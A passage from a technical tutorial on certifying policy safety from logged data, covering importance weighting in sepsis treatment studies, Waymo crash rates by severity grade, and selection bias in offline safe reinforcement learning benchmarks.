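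If doctors give the higher of two doses half the time and a slightly different target policy gives it 61% of the time, the ratios are 1.22 for the higher dose and 0.78 for the lower, and their average square is about 1.05. After 20 steps, E[w²] is 2.7, so 10,000 logged runs are equivalent to about 3,800 runs of the target policy. After 200 steps, E[w²] is about 17,000, and 10,000 logged runs are equivalent to fewer than one.

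Larger changes to the policy make the weights unreliable in fewer steps. Pei and colleagues limit the change by choosing the best of N treatments that the language model proposes, which makes any treatment at most N times as likely as it was under the model alone. But even with N = 2, the bound on the product of these ratios over 13 steps is 2^13 = 8,192. With continuous doses, the weights can have infinite variance after a single step. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both policies draw the dose from normal distributions with the same mean, and the variance is infinite if the target policy's standard deviation is at least √2 times the doctors'.

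### The Kullback–Leibler rule

E[w²] can overstate how much data an estimate needs, because a few enormous weights can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove a rule that is less sensitive to them. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log w over the runs of the target policy:

KL = Σ P_target(h) × log[P_target(h)/P_log(h)],

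where the sum covers every possible run h. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical. The rule is that accurate estimation takes about exp(KL) runs, provided log w does not vary too much.

In the two-dose example, each step adds 0.025 to the divergence. After 200 steps it is about 5, so the rule gives exp(5), or roughly 150 runs, instead of 17,000. This is only a rough estimate, because the required number can differ from exp(KL) by a factor of about e^s, where s is the typical variation in log w. Here s is about 3, so the factor is about 20 in either direction.

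By this rule, a log of 10,000 runs seems large enough, but the rule concerns the target's runs as a whole. About 9% of those runs, the ones with the higher dose in at least 132 of the 200 steps, have weights above 10,000, and more than 90% of logs of this size contain none of them. If that much medication killed every patient who received it and nobody else died, p would be about 9% and the log would usually show no deaths. The effective sample size wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it comes out too high when the log lacks the largest weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis likewise warn against judging an estimate by the variance in its own sample.

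They prove a separate version for rare events, in which the divergence compares only the target's violating runs with the log. A violating run is w/p times as likely among those runs as in the log, so the required number becomes

exp(average of log(w/p) over the target's violating runs) = (geometric mean of their weights)/p.

This is similar to the w̄/p from the diabetes example, but with a geometric mean instead of an ordinary one. If every weight is 1, the number is 1/p, only a hundredth of the runs we needed for a 10% error in the robot's failure rate.

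### Policies that always choose the same dose

In each state, a deterministic policy gives every treatment except one a probability of zero, so a single disagreement with the doctor makes the weight of the patient's whole stay zero. If a doctor agrees with the policy 80% of the time, independently at each step, only 5.5% of 13-step stays have a nonzero weight.

In Gottesman and colleagues' test set, only 25 of the 3,855 patients received treatment that matched the learned policy at every step, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that copied the doctors' most common choice in each state matched only 167 patients. In one comparison, a policy of never treating anyone appeared to outperform all the others, because the only patients who matched it had needed no fluids or vasopressors.

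Making the policy less rigid keeps more patients in the evaluation. In Sun and Tang's version, each disagreement multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of zero. But the evaluation then applies to the modified policy, which is designed to follow its own recommendations throughout a 13-step stay only about 25% of the time. A certificate for that policy does not cover a system that always gives the recommended dose.

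### Treatments that doctors never give

More records will eventually include enough matching patients if doctors and the target policy disagree only by chance, but they won't help if doctors never give a treatment that the target policy would use. Suppose 2% of the target policy's patients would receive such a treatment. The log would have the same distribution whether all of those patients would survive or all would die, so no method can tell the two cases apart, however long the log is.

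We can still put limits on p. As with the large insulin dose, the weights average less than 1, here 0.98, so the gap is 2% of the target's runs. If deaths among the other patients make up 5% of the target's runs, p is between 5% and 7%. The tail mean can be much more uncertain. Suppose organ damage can be at most D, and the tail mean at τ = 0.10 would be 0.1 D if the untried treatment were harmless. If the treatment instead caused damage D in every patient, those patients would make up a fifth of the worst 10% of runs, and the tail mean would nearly triple.

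Chen and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that one such gap makes the two policies' runs mutually singular, meaning that they have nothing in common. The 98% of patients who never receive the untried treatment remain comparable. Chen and colleagues also describe work by Khan and colleagues that narrows the limits by assuming that outcomes change smoothly with the patient's condition.

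Learning can push a policy towards these gaps. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated almost all such patients aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option with no record of bad outcomes. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) leaves one method's MIMIC-III estimates out of a figure because its weights had so little overlap.

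### When the dosing probabilities are unknown

Every weight so far has used the logging policy's true probabilities. A hospital records the dose but not how likely the doctor was to choose it, so researchers have to estimate that probability from what doctors did with similar patients. The errors multiply across steps, as the weights do. If the estimated probabilities are 10% too high at every step, the weight of a 13-step stay is too low by a factor of 3.5.

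In Rhee's stroke study, the largest weight was 9.8 × 10^14, from only two decisions, so at least one ratio exceeded 30 million. The fitted model had therefore assigned a probability below one in 30 million to a treatment that a doctor actually chose. This is more likely an error in the model than an accurate description of doctors.

Estimated probabilities can nevertheless work better than true ones. Suppose doctors choose between two doses by tossing a coin, and 60 of 100 patients happen to receive the higher dose. If the target policy always gives that dose, the true probability of 0.5 gives each of those 60 patients a weight of 2, for a total of 120 instead of 100. Using the observed share of 0.6 makes each weight 1/0.6 and the total 100, which corrects for the chance excess of higher doses. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) analyse this effect in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance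 Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*. Estimating the probabilities from a longer patient history lowers the variance in large samples but adds bias in small ones. Their proof assumes that the fitted family of models contains the true logging policy. A certificate needs the same assumption and must also allow for error in the estimated weights.

### When doctors saw more than the record shows

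A perfect fit to the records is not enough if doctors also acted on something that nobody wrote down. For example, half of a group of patients with identical records might have looked worse at the bedside.

| Patients | Share given the high dose | Death rate, high dose | Death rate, low dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look worse | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Look better | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The high dose helps both halves. The death rate would be 17.5% if everyone received the high dose and 25% if everyone received the low dose. In the record, however, each dose has a probability of one half, so every patient who received the target's dose gets a weight of 2. The estimated death rates are then 25% for the high dose and 16% for the low dose, which reverses the ranking. A longer log would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

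This problem is called hidden, or unmeasured, confounding, and researchers cannot detect it from the log alone. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* lists information that intensive-care records may not fully capture, including control of the infection's source, decisions about antimicrobial drugs and clinicians' judgement. A review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes that the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding is rarely true.

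We can get a valid bound if we know, from outside the data, a minimum probability for the treatment. Suppose we know that every patient, however ill they looked, had at least a 20% chance of the low dose. Then no true weight can exceed 5. In the example, 8% of all patients received the low dose and died, so the death rate under a low-dose policy is at most 5 × 8% = 40%. This bound is loose, and it gets looser with every decision. Here the true weight can be 2.5 times the estimated one, and over 13 steps that factor compounds to about 149,000.

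Even when the relevant information is recorded, an estimate can be wrong if a model adjusts for that information badly. Rhee compared a learned policy with doctors on 35,744 stroke patients, scoring each patient by disability after a year. The policy appeared better by 0.0133 on a scale where the full range of disability is 1. Rhee then used a second model to predict each patient's disability from their condition at admission and subtracted this prediction from their score, and the advantage became −0.0004. A policy cannot change a patient's condition at admission, so exact learning and evaluation would have given the same difference with or without the subtraction. The original advantage therefore probably came from errors in separating the severity of the stroke from the effect of the drugs.

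### Clipping and averaging

The simplest remedy for large weights is clipping, which replaces any weight above a cap M with M. This reduces the variance but also lowers the estimated harm. In the diabetes example, runs with the large, rarely logged dose had a weight of 100. With a cap of 10, they would contribute 0.1% to the estimate of p instead of 1%, and more data would not correct this. Clipping assumes that runs with large weights contribute little harm, which is hard to check when those runs are rare. Clipping the weights of harmless runs is safer, as we saw in the same example.

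Caps also differ greatly in strength. Sun and Tang cap the weight of an H-step run at 1.438^H, which is about 1,400 for 20 steps but 4 trillion for 80. *EHR-MPC* describes a cap of 10 on the cumulative weight, but its formula applies the cap to each step's ratio, so the product over 13 steps could still reach 10^13.

Log-sum-exponential averaging reduces the influence of large values gradually. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025) propose it for logs with one decision per run in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. Applied to costs, it replaces the average of w × C with

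−(1/k) × log[(1/n) Σ exp(−k × w_i × C_i)],

where k is a positive number that the user chooses. When w × C is large, the exponential is almost zero, and making the run ten times worse barely changes the result.

Behnamnia and colleagues tested the formula with k = 0.1 on values drawn from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5 and a true mean of 1. With 10,000 values, the formula's average squared error was 0.05, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary average. But its estimates were about 16% too low at every sample size from 10 to 10,000. They designed the method for rewards, where an estimate that is too low is cautious, but underestimating costs makes a policy look safer than it is.

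The formula can also understate the effect of a severe run that has an ordinary weight. Suppose 1% of runs have a cost of 500, the rest have a cost of 0, and every weight is 1. The true average is 5, and clipping the weights at 10 leaves it unchanged. The log-sum-exponential average with k = 0.1 is only 0.1. A smaller k reduces this error but gives less protection against large weights. The guarantees also assume a limit on some moment of the weighted values, much like the moment cap we used for trading losses.

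### Weights for states, and learned models

Jiang and Xie give an example of how whole-run weights can waste data. There is one state with two actions. The logging policy picks between them at random, and the target policy always takes the same one. After 13 steps, only one run in 8,192 matches the target, although the log contains plenty of evidence about both actions. State-based weights make use of that evidence because they are calculated for each step, as how many times as often the target policy is in that state and takes that action as the logging policy. In this example, the matching action has a weight of 2 at every step, however long the run is.

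This works for average costs, and for death if we assign a cost of 1 to the step at which the patient dies. It does not work directly for a limit on total organ damage. Suppose 10% of patients suffer damage of 60 at each of two steps, and the threshold is 100. Then p is 10% if the same patients are harmed both times and zero if different patients are, although the average damage at each step is the same in both cases. Adding the damage so far to the state solves this, but the log must then cover every relevant combination of condition and past damage, and severe runs have the fewest examples.

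State-based weights also assume that the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. The learned policy can depend heavily on how that state is defined. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first policy on only about 26% of treatments.

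The weights also have to be learned, which requires strong assumptions, as Li and Jiang (2026) note in *Q-MMR*. Their method instead learns a separate weight for each record by matching the predictions of a family of value functions, which give the expected future reward from each state and action. The family only has to contain the target policy's true value function. The guarantee covers average reward, so a user concerned with the worst runs would need a different one.

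A learned model of future cost can avoid importance weights. Fitted Q evaluation, the most common version, repeatedly fits the model to the cost of the current step plus the model's previous prediction of the cost from the next step onward. Its standard guarantee requires that the model can represent the result of every such update, a stronger condition than being able to represent the true expected future cost. It also requires the log to cover the states and actions that the target policy reaches. Where coverage is missing, the model still produces a prediction, and if the log contains few severe patients, its predictions for them may resemble the outcomes of milder patients.

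The resulting errors can be large. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as 100 and death as −100, reduced by 5% for each step before the outcome. With an average stay of 13 steps, a policy that saved everyone would score about 50. Their model predicted about 70 for the learned policy, which would mean no deaths and stays of less than half the usual length.

The usual confidence intervals may not reveal such errors. For Sun and Tang's one-hour policy, fitted Q evaluation estimated a survival rate of 94.4%, with a 95% interval from 94.7% to 94.9% that does not contain the estimate. The interval from weighted patients was about 20 times as wide. Both intervals come from resampling patients, and an error the model makes in every sample does not widen the fitted Q interval.

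## Driverless cars: counting crashes by grade of severity

The sepsis studies lost most of their sample of patients because doctors and the learned policies chose different treatments. A driverless taxi fleet avoids this problem because it logs its own driving, so every importance weight is 1. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes one of the largest such logs. According to its safety data page, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

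We can treat each mile as a run. Almost every mile passes without harm, and the outcomes of the rest range from a scratched bumper to a death. Waymo counts crashes at several grades of severity, without putting a price on them, and compares each count with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. We calculated the counts below from the percentages and differences on Waymo's page.

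| Grade | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo crashes per 100 million miles (95% interval) | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 67 (58–78) | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 29 (23–37) | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 1.1 (0.2–3.2) | 95% (85–99%) |

We calculated the intervals from the Poisson distribution, which is used for counts of events over miles as the binomial is for counts over separate runs. We treated the human rate as exact. As with the walking robot, the precision depends on the number of events. The limits for injury crashes are within about 16% of the estimate, while the upper limit for serious crashes is almost three times the estimate.

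The data for single cities are even sparser. Waymo's page lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, based on 8.6 million miles of driving. At the human rate, that distance would produce about 1.9 serious crashes on average, so a fleet no better than human drivers would have none 15% of the time.

### Miles needed for each grade

By the rule of three, a fleet with no crashes of a given grade can show that its rate is lower than the human rate once its mileage reaches about 3 divided by the human rate per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this rule to deaths in their 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in about 16 months.

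| Grade | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a lower rate | Miles for a 10% standard error in Waymo's rate (about 100 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 377 | 0.8 million | 150 million |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 161 | 1.9 million | 340 million |
| Serious injury or death | 21 | 14 million | About 9 billion |
| Death | 1.10 | 272 million | 9 billion, if Waymo's rate equals the human rate |

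The rate in the last row comes from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A fleet needs more miles as human driving gets safer. At the 2023 rate of 1.26, it needed 238 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles.

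Waymo has now driven about as many miles as the calculation needs, but the log must also contain no deaths. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* (2025) covers the first fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo, which happened in January 2025. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it was leaving the road to enter a car park. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital.

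With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound is 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the human rate of 1.10. Getting the bound below the human rate would take a total of 572 million miles with no further deaths. In August 2026 a pedestrian in Dallas died after an SUV knocked him into a Waymo's lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*. Three deaths raise the requirement to 705 million miles. Whoever runs this test also has to fix the mileage in advance, because a company that checks its record every quarter and stops at the first favourable result gets many chances to pass by luck.

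Waymo's log is too short to show whether its cars kill more people than human drivers do, and Waymo gives the same reason for not reporting deaths separately. The national rate is also a poor comparison, because it counts deaths per mile on all roads, including rural roads and freeways, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national total rises by one death, but two vehicles were in a fatal crash.

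### Building a severity bound from the grades

Instead of estimating the average severity of the worst runs (the tail mean), we can grade crashes by severity and estimate the probability that a run reaches each grade or worse. We can first use the grades to bound the tail mean, to see what this approach gains.

Let D₁, D₂ and so on be the highest cost a crash of each grade can have, with D₀ = 0, and let u₁, u₂ and so on be upper limits on the rate of crashes of that grade or worse. A cost between D₁ and D₂ requires a crash of grade 2 or worse, so the integral for the tail mean splits into one piece per grade:

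tail mean ≤ Σ (D_k − D_(k−1)) × min(1, u_k/τ).

The next table uses invented counts from 100 million miles and a tail fraction τ of one mile in 100,000, so the worst share is 1,000 miles. Each upper limit has 98.75% confidence, so all four hold at once with at least 95% confidence.

| Grade | Highest cost | Crashes of this grade or worse | Upper limit | Added to tail mean, using the counts | Added to tail mean, using the limits |
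|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | €20,000 | 400 | 447 | €8,000 | €8,900 |
| Injury | €200,000 | 60 | 80 | €10,800 | €14,400 |
| Serious injury | €2 million | 3 | 9.7 | €5,400 | €17,500 |
| Death | €20 million | 0 | 4.4 | €0 | €78,900 |
| Total | | | | €24,200 | €119,700 |

The upper bound is about five times the estimate from the counts, and the fatal grade, which had no events, accounts for more than four-fifths of the difference. Knowing the damage-only rate exactly would lower the bound by only about €900. Giving the fatal grade four of the five percentage points of error probability would lower it a little, to about €103,000. With ten times as many miles and still no deaths, the fatal grade's contribution (the last row) would fall to €7,900.

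The bound also depends on the assumed maximum cost. If a crash with a bus full of passengers could cost €100 million, the bound in the last row would rise to about €429,000 with the same log.

The compromise is to keep the grades separate and set a limit for each. A regulator might require fewer than 100 injury crashes and fewer than 5 serious ones per 100 million miles. Waymo's record would meet both limits, since its 95% upper bounds are 76 and 2.9. The regulator doesn't have to assign a number to the severity of an injury or set a maximum severity, and the injury limit can be certified even when data on deaths are scarce. However, the limits don't control severity within the top grade, where a crash that kills one person counts the same as one that kills 20.

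The count for each grade should also include all more severe crashes. If serious injuries were counted alone, a car whose crashes killed people instead of injuring them would look safer. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries for this reason.

### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims come closer to measuring severity in money because each claim is a request for payment. They also reflect responsibility, whereas Waymo's crash counts include every crash regardless of fault. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared third-party liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Over the first 3.8 million miles, property-damage claims against Waymo were 76% less frequent, and there were no bodily-injury claims.

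*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the follow-up over 25.3 million miles. Property-damage claims were 88% less frequent and bodily-injury claims 92% less frequent than for the overall driving population. Compared with recent car models with modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reduction in bodily-injury claims relative to the overall driving population fell from 100% to 92% with the longer record, which shows why a short record without claims proves little.

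These figures are still claim frequencies, so they add two more violation probabilities but not an average cost. Payment amounts would give an estimate of severity. If the policy caps each payout, the most the insurer can pay per claim is also known, although the victims' losses can exceed it.

### Matching the human comparison

Waymo's own data are enough to calculate an upper bound on its crash rate, but showing that it drives more safely than people also requires data on human crashes. Human drivers leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported, so Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human injury-crash rate upward to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The uncertainty about underreporting is larger than the sampling error in the first table, and more miles won't reduce it.

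Minor crashes are the hardest to compare with human driving. Waymo had to report almost any contact, and in 41% of its reported crashes, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Few people would report such a crash to the police. In June 2025, new federal rules raised the reporting threshold for some minor crashes but not for others. No human data follow the same pattern, so Waymo (2025) announced in its release notes that it would stop making this comparison. Minor crashes therefore provide the most data but have the worst human benchmark. The most severe crashes are well recorded, but there are almost none to count. Airbag crashes are a useful middle grade because an automatic system determines whether the airbag opens.

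Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, took a different approach in *Rise of the machines*. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard, even counting doubtful cases. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

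The reduction varied widely by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* lists reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's page gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different grades of severity and different periods. Waymo also adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where it drives most, which tend to be denser and riskier.

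Neither comparison accounts for every difference between Waymo's driving and human driving. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the car is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

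*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids mileage altogether by comparing the mix of crash types, but this method gives no crash rates.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. In October 2025, for example, a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. Nothing touched it, but a car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Leaving these crashes out keeps the match with the human data fair, but a car that causes crashes by stopping in bad places would look safer than it is.

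### Faults that hit the whole fleet

The Poisson intervals assume that crashes happen independently, but a single event can cause several. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, had logged more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026. In April, many of its cars stopped across Wuhan at the same time, some on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have resulted.

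For a fault like this, the number of days matters more than the number of miles. If a fleet runs for 1,000 days without a fleet-wide failure, we can conclude only that such failures happen less than about once a year, whether the fleet has ten cars or ten thousand. A larger fleet will also have more crashes when the fault occurs.

### When old miles count for new software

Each software release is a new policy. If Waymo judged each release only on its own miles, it would need 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that the release had fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. The fleet drives about 17 million miles a month, so a release would have to stay in service for most of a month. To show the same for deaths, it would have to stay in service for well over a year.

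Waymo therefore pools all its miles. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data, that most of the miles are recent, and that researchers studying automatic braking also pool data from several manufacturers' systems. These are good reasons to pool for measuring how the technology has performed so far. Waymo relies on a separate process to approve new releases before deployment.

We can use a pooled log to certify the average rate across releases, weighted by the miles each one drove. The bound on this average also holds for the newest release if that release is no worse than the average. If it could be worse by up to a known factor, we can multiply the bound by that factor, much as we used the largest weight to certify one policy from another's log. The pooled upper bound on serious crashes is 2.9 per 100 million miles and the human rate is 21, so a new release could be seven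 times as bad as the average and still have a lower rate than human drivers, but there is no such margin for deaths.

The more frequent grades provide a partial check. The fleet should have about 11.5 injury crashes in a month. An alarm set at 18 would go off by chance less than 5% of the time and would catch a release that doubled the rate nearly 90% of the time. The same doubling would raise the expected number of serious crashes from about 0.2 to 0.4, a change too small to detect.

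So far the reductions in the frequent grades look stable. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 82% below the human rate at the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles, and still 82% below it six months and 100 million miles later, so the reduction over the newer miles must also have been close to 82%. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis by Kusano and colleagues, published in 2025 and covering 56.7 million miles, found similar reductions for particular crash types. Waymo's summary lists 92% for pedestrian injuries and 96% for injuries at intersections, compared with 93% and 96% now.

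Pooling is therefore defensible for small updates to cars on the same kinds of roads, provided that the frequent grades stay steady and testing before release gives a reason to expect the severe grades to stay steady too. It isn't defensible when a change could affect severe crashes without affecting minor ones. Adding freeway driving is such a change, because crashes at high speed do more harm. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 after a string of incidents, and that Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere.

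Moving to a new city is less drastic if its streets resemble those in the log. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Reweighting the logged miles can correct for a different mix of familiar streets, but not for snow, because the cities in the log get almost none.

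## Offline safety benchmarks: learning a policy from the logs that must also judge it

So far we have mostly judged policies fixed in advance. An offline learner chooses its policy from the log, and we may then have to use the same log to check that the policy is safe. This is harder because a learner that searches for low estimated costs also finds places where the estimates from the log are too low.

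### What the standard benchmark measures

The usual test bed is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has 38 simulated tasks and just over 75,000 logged runs, about 2,000 per task. The cost limits below come from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

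| Simulator | Tasks | Logged runs | Typical sources of cost | Cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 51,709 | Entering a hazard zone, moving too fast | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 14,498 | Leaving the safe region, moving too fast | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | Hitting another vehicle, leaving the road | 10, 20, 40 |

A learner must maximise reward while keeping the average total cost within the limit. The benchmark divides a policy's average cost by the limit and counts the policy as safe if the result is below 1. Each published figure averages results over three cost limits, three training runs with different random seeds, and 20 test runs of each policy. This averaging can hide a failure, because a method with costs of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.7 times its three limits scores 0.9 and counts as safe.

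The logs also differ from the record of a system in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues trained many policies under different cost limits, pooled their runs, and removed runs that were too similar to others in cost and reward, so the share of high-cost runs in such a log is not the violation probability of any policy. The logging policies are also unknown, so a learner would have to estimate any importance weights, as with hospital records.

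On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a policy that imitated every logged run had an average cost of 2.3 times the limit. Imitating only the runs within the limit reduced this to 0.6 times the limit. Methods that predict future costs were erratic. CPQ, for example, had a cost of 12.5 times the limit on a button-pressing task, but almost no cost or reward on the driving tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the predicted costs, since an underestimate removes the penalty for a dangerous action.

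All the test runs come from the simulator, so the benchmark measures how well a method learns a policy from a log, but not whether one could have established from the log that the policy was safe.

### Ten runs for the worst tenth

DSRL uses 20 test runs per policy, so the worst tenth would contain only two runs, and 20 runs without a violation certify only that p is below 14%. Tetteh and Fleming used 100 test runs per policy in their study of tail costs. They trained each policy by interaction with Safety-Gymnasium, not from logs, for up to a million steps, enough for 1,000 full-length runs. They called a policy "tail-safe" if its ten highest-cost test runs had an average cost of at most 25.

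None of the five standard methods passed on the navigation tasks, where the worst tenth of runs averaged between 110 and 455. Stronger penalties didn't help. On the task studied most closely, reward fell towards zero while the average for the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

The results were better on running tasks, where a robot only has to stay below a speed limit. A method that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work passed with every random seed on three of four running tasks, but on none of four navigation tasks. They suggest that the difference comes from how often a policy produces runs that are both safe and rewarding. On two running tasks, at least 99.5% of runs were safe and most of these earned a high reward, while on one navigation task only 7% were safe.

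Ten runs give a rough estimate. Suppose that exactly 10% of a policy's runs cost more than 25, and that their excess over 25 follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 114. The true tail mean at τ = 0.10 is then 139, the figure we saw earlier for policies trained with Constrained Policy Optimization. An estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of

114 × √(1.9/10) ≈ 50,

or 36% of the true value. The standard error of the violation probability from the same runs is 3 percentage points, or 30% of its true value. As estimates, the two are about equally rough.

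They differ much more as certificates. Ten violations in 100 runs give a 95% upper bound of 16.4% on p, but every bound on the tail mean in the walking robot's table equals the maximum cost D, because 100 runs are too few to give a tighter bound at a tail fraction of 0.10.

Even a set of test runs without any cost may give only a loose bound on the tail mean. On one running task, the adapted method had no cost in any test run. Each step there costs 0 or 1, so D is 1,000. A hundred such runs are enough to certify that p is below 3%, but they bound the tail mean only at 1,000 × 0.0295/0.10 = 295, almost 12 times the budget of 25. Certifying a tail mean of 25 would take about 1,200 runs without any cost. By contrast, 100 runs with four or fewer violations are enough to certify that at most 10% of runs cost more than 25.

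Averaging over random seeds doesn't solve this. Each seed produces a different policy, so the average describes the training method, but a certificate has to cover the deployed policy. On the same running task, policies from one standard method had a tail mean that averaged 597 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 425.

### The best of 50 candidates

Suppose a learner produces 50 candidate policies, each with a true violation probability of 5%. We evaluate each one on 100 independent runs of its own and choose the one with the fewest violations.

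| Violations in 100 runs | 95% upper bound on p | Chance for one candidate | Chance for the best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 26% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 59% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 8.1% | 15% |
| 3 or more | 7.6% or more | 88% | 0.2% |

The chosen candidate has 0.9 violations on average, so it appears to violate in about 0.9% of runs when the true rate is 5%. The first two rows give how often the certificate falls below that true rate. This happens 3.7% of the time for a single candidate, within the 5% error rate that the method allows, but 85% of the time for the best of 50.

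Rare, severe accidents make selection even less informative. If each of the 50 candidates has a 1% chance per run of an accident with a cost of 1,000, and no other costs, its true tail mean at τ = 0.10 is 100. About 18 of them will have no accident in 100 runs and will therefore have an estimated tail mean of zero, although they are no safer than the other 32.

Candidate policies evaluated on the same log have correlated errors, which reduces the selection bias, and fifty identical policies would cause none. But a learner that adjusts a neural network compares far more than 50 policies, and it can move towards actions that happen to have no severe run in the log, as the sepsis policies did when they recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

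Liu and colleagues tested a related weakness by relabelling some high-cost runs as low-cost and raising their rewards. Several methods then learned much worse policies, and CPQ's costs rose sharply on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

One remedy is to correct for the number of candidates. With 50 candidates, each bound may be wrong only 0.1% of the time, so that all 50 hold together with 95% confidence. After n runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is then 6.9/n instead of 3/n, so reaching the same bound takes 2.3 times as many runs. The correction requires a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the runs used to judge them.

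The other remedy is to set some runs aside before learning starts, choose one policy using the rest, and judge it on the runs set aside. The ordinary 95% bound is then valid however the learner searched. With 1,000 runs, holding out half and finding no violations among them gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the violation rate, slightly tighter than the 0.69% from using all 1,000 with the correction for 50 candidates. Holding out less than 43% of the runs would give a looser bound than the correction does.

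Splitting the log leaves fewer runs to learn from. If the log has ten severe runs, an even split leaves the learner about five. An even split also doubles the allowance for a possible freak accident in any certificate on the tail mean, because that allowance is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of held-out runs. If the held-out runs come from another policy, weighting them reduces the effective sample size further. Half of a typical DSRL log is 1,000 runs. If those carry only as much information as 100 runs of the new policy, a record without violations supports an upper limit of about 3% on the violation probability at best.

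The held-out runs also work as an independent test only once. If the policy fails and somebody trains another one to pass the same test, they are using the held-out runs to select a policy.

In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) split the log by whole runs, which keeps related steps together, and use one part to fit a safety classifier and another to calibrate it. They also set aside some states to decide when to stop training, but these only show whether the classifications have stopped changing, not whether they are correct. They still test the final policy by running it in the simulator.

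### How much data learning takes

Theorists use "pessimism" to protect a learner from gaps in a log. The learner rates each action as worse than its records suggest, by a margin that shrinks as the log includes more records of that action. An action with no records gets the largest penalty, so the absence of recorded bad outcomes does not by itself make the learner prefer it.

The log then needs to cover only the best policy, not every policy the learner considers, and the amount of data required depends on how well it does so. Coverage is usually measured by C*. For each state, action and step, divide the probability that the best policy reaches that state and takes that action at that step by the same probability for the logging policy. C* is the largest of these ratios. If the probability is 1% for the best policy and 0.01% for the logging policy, C* is at least 100.

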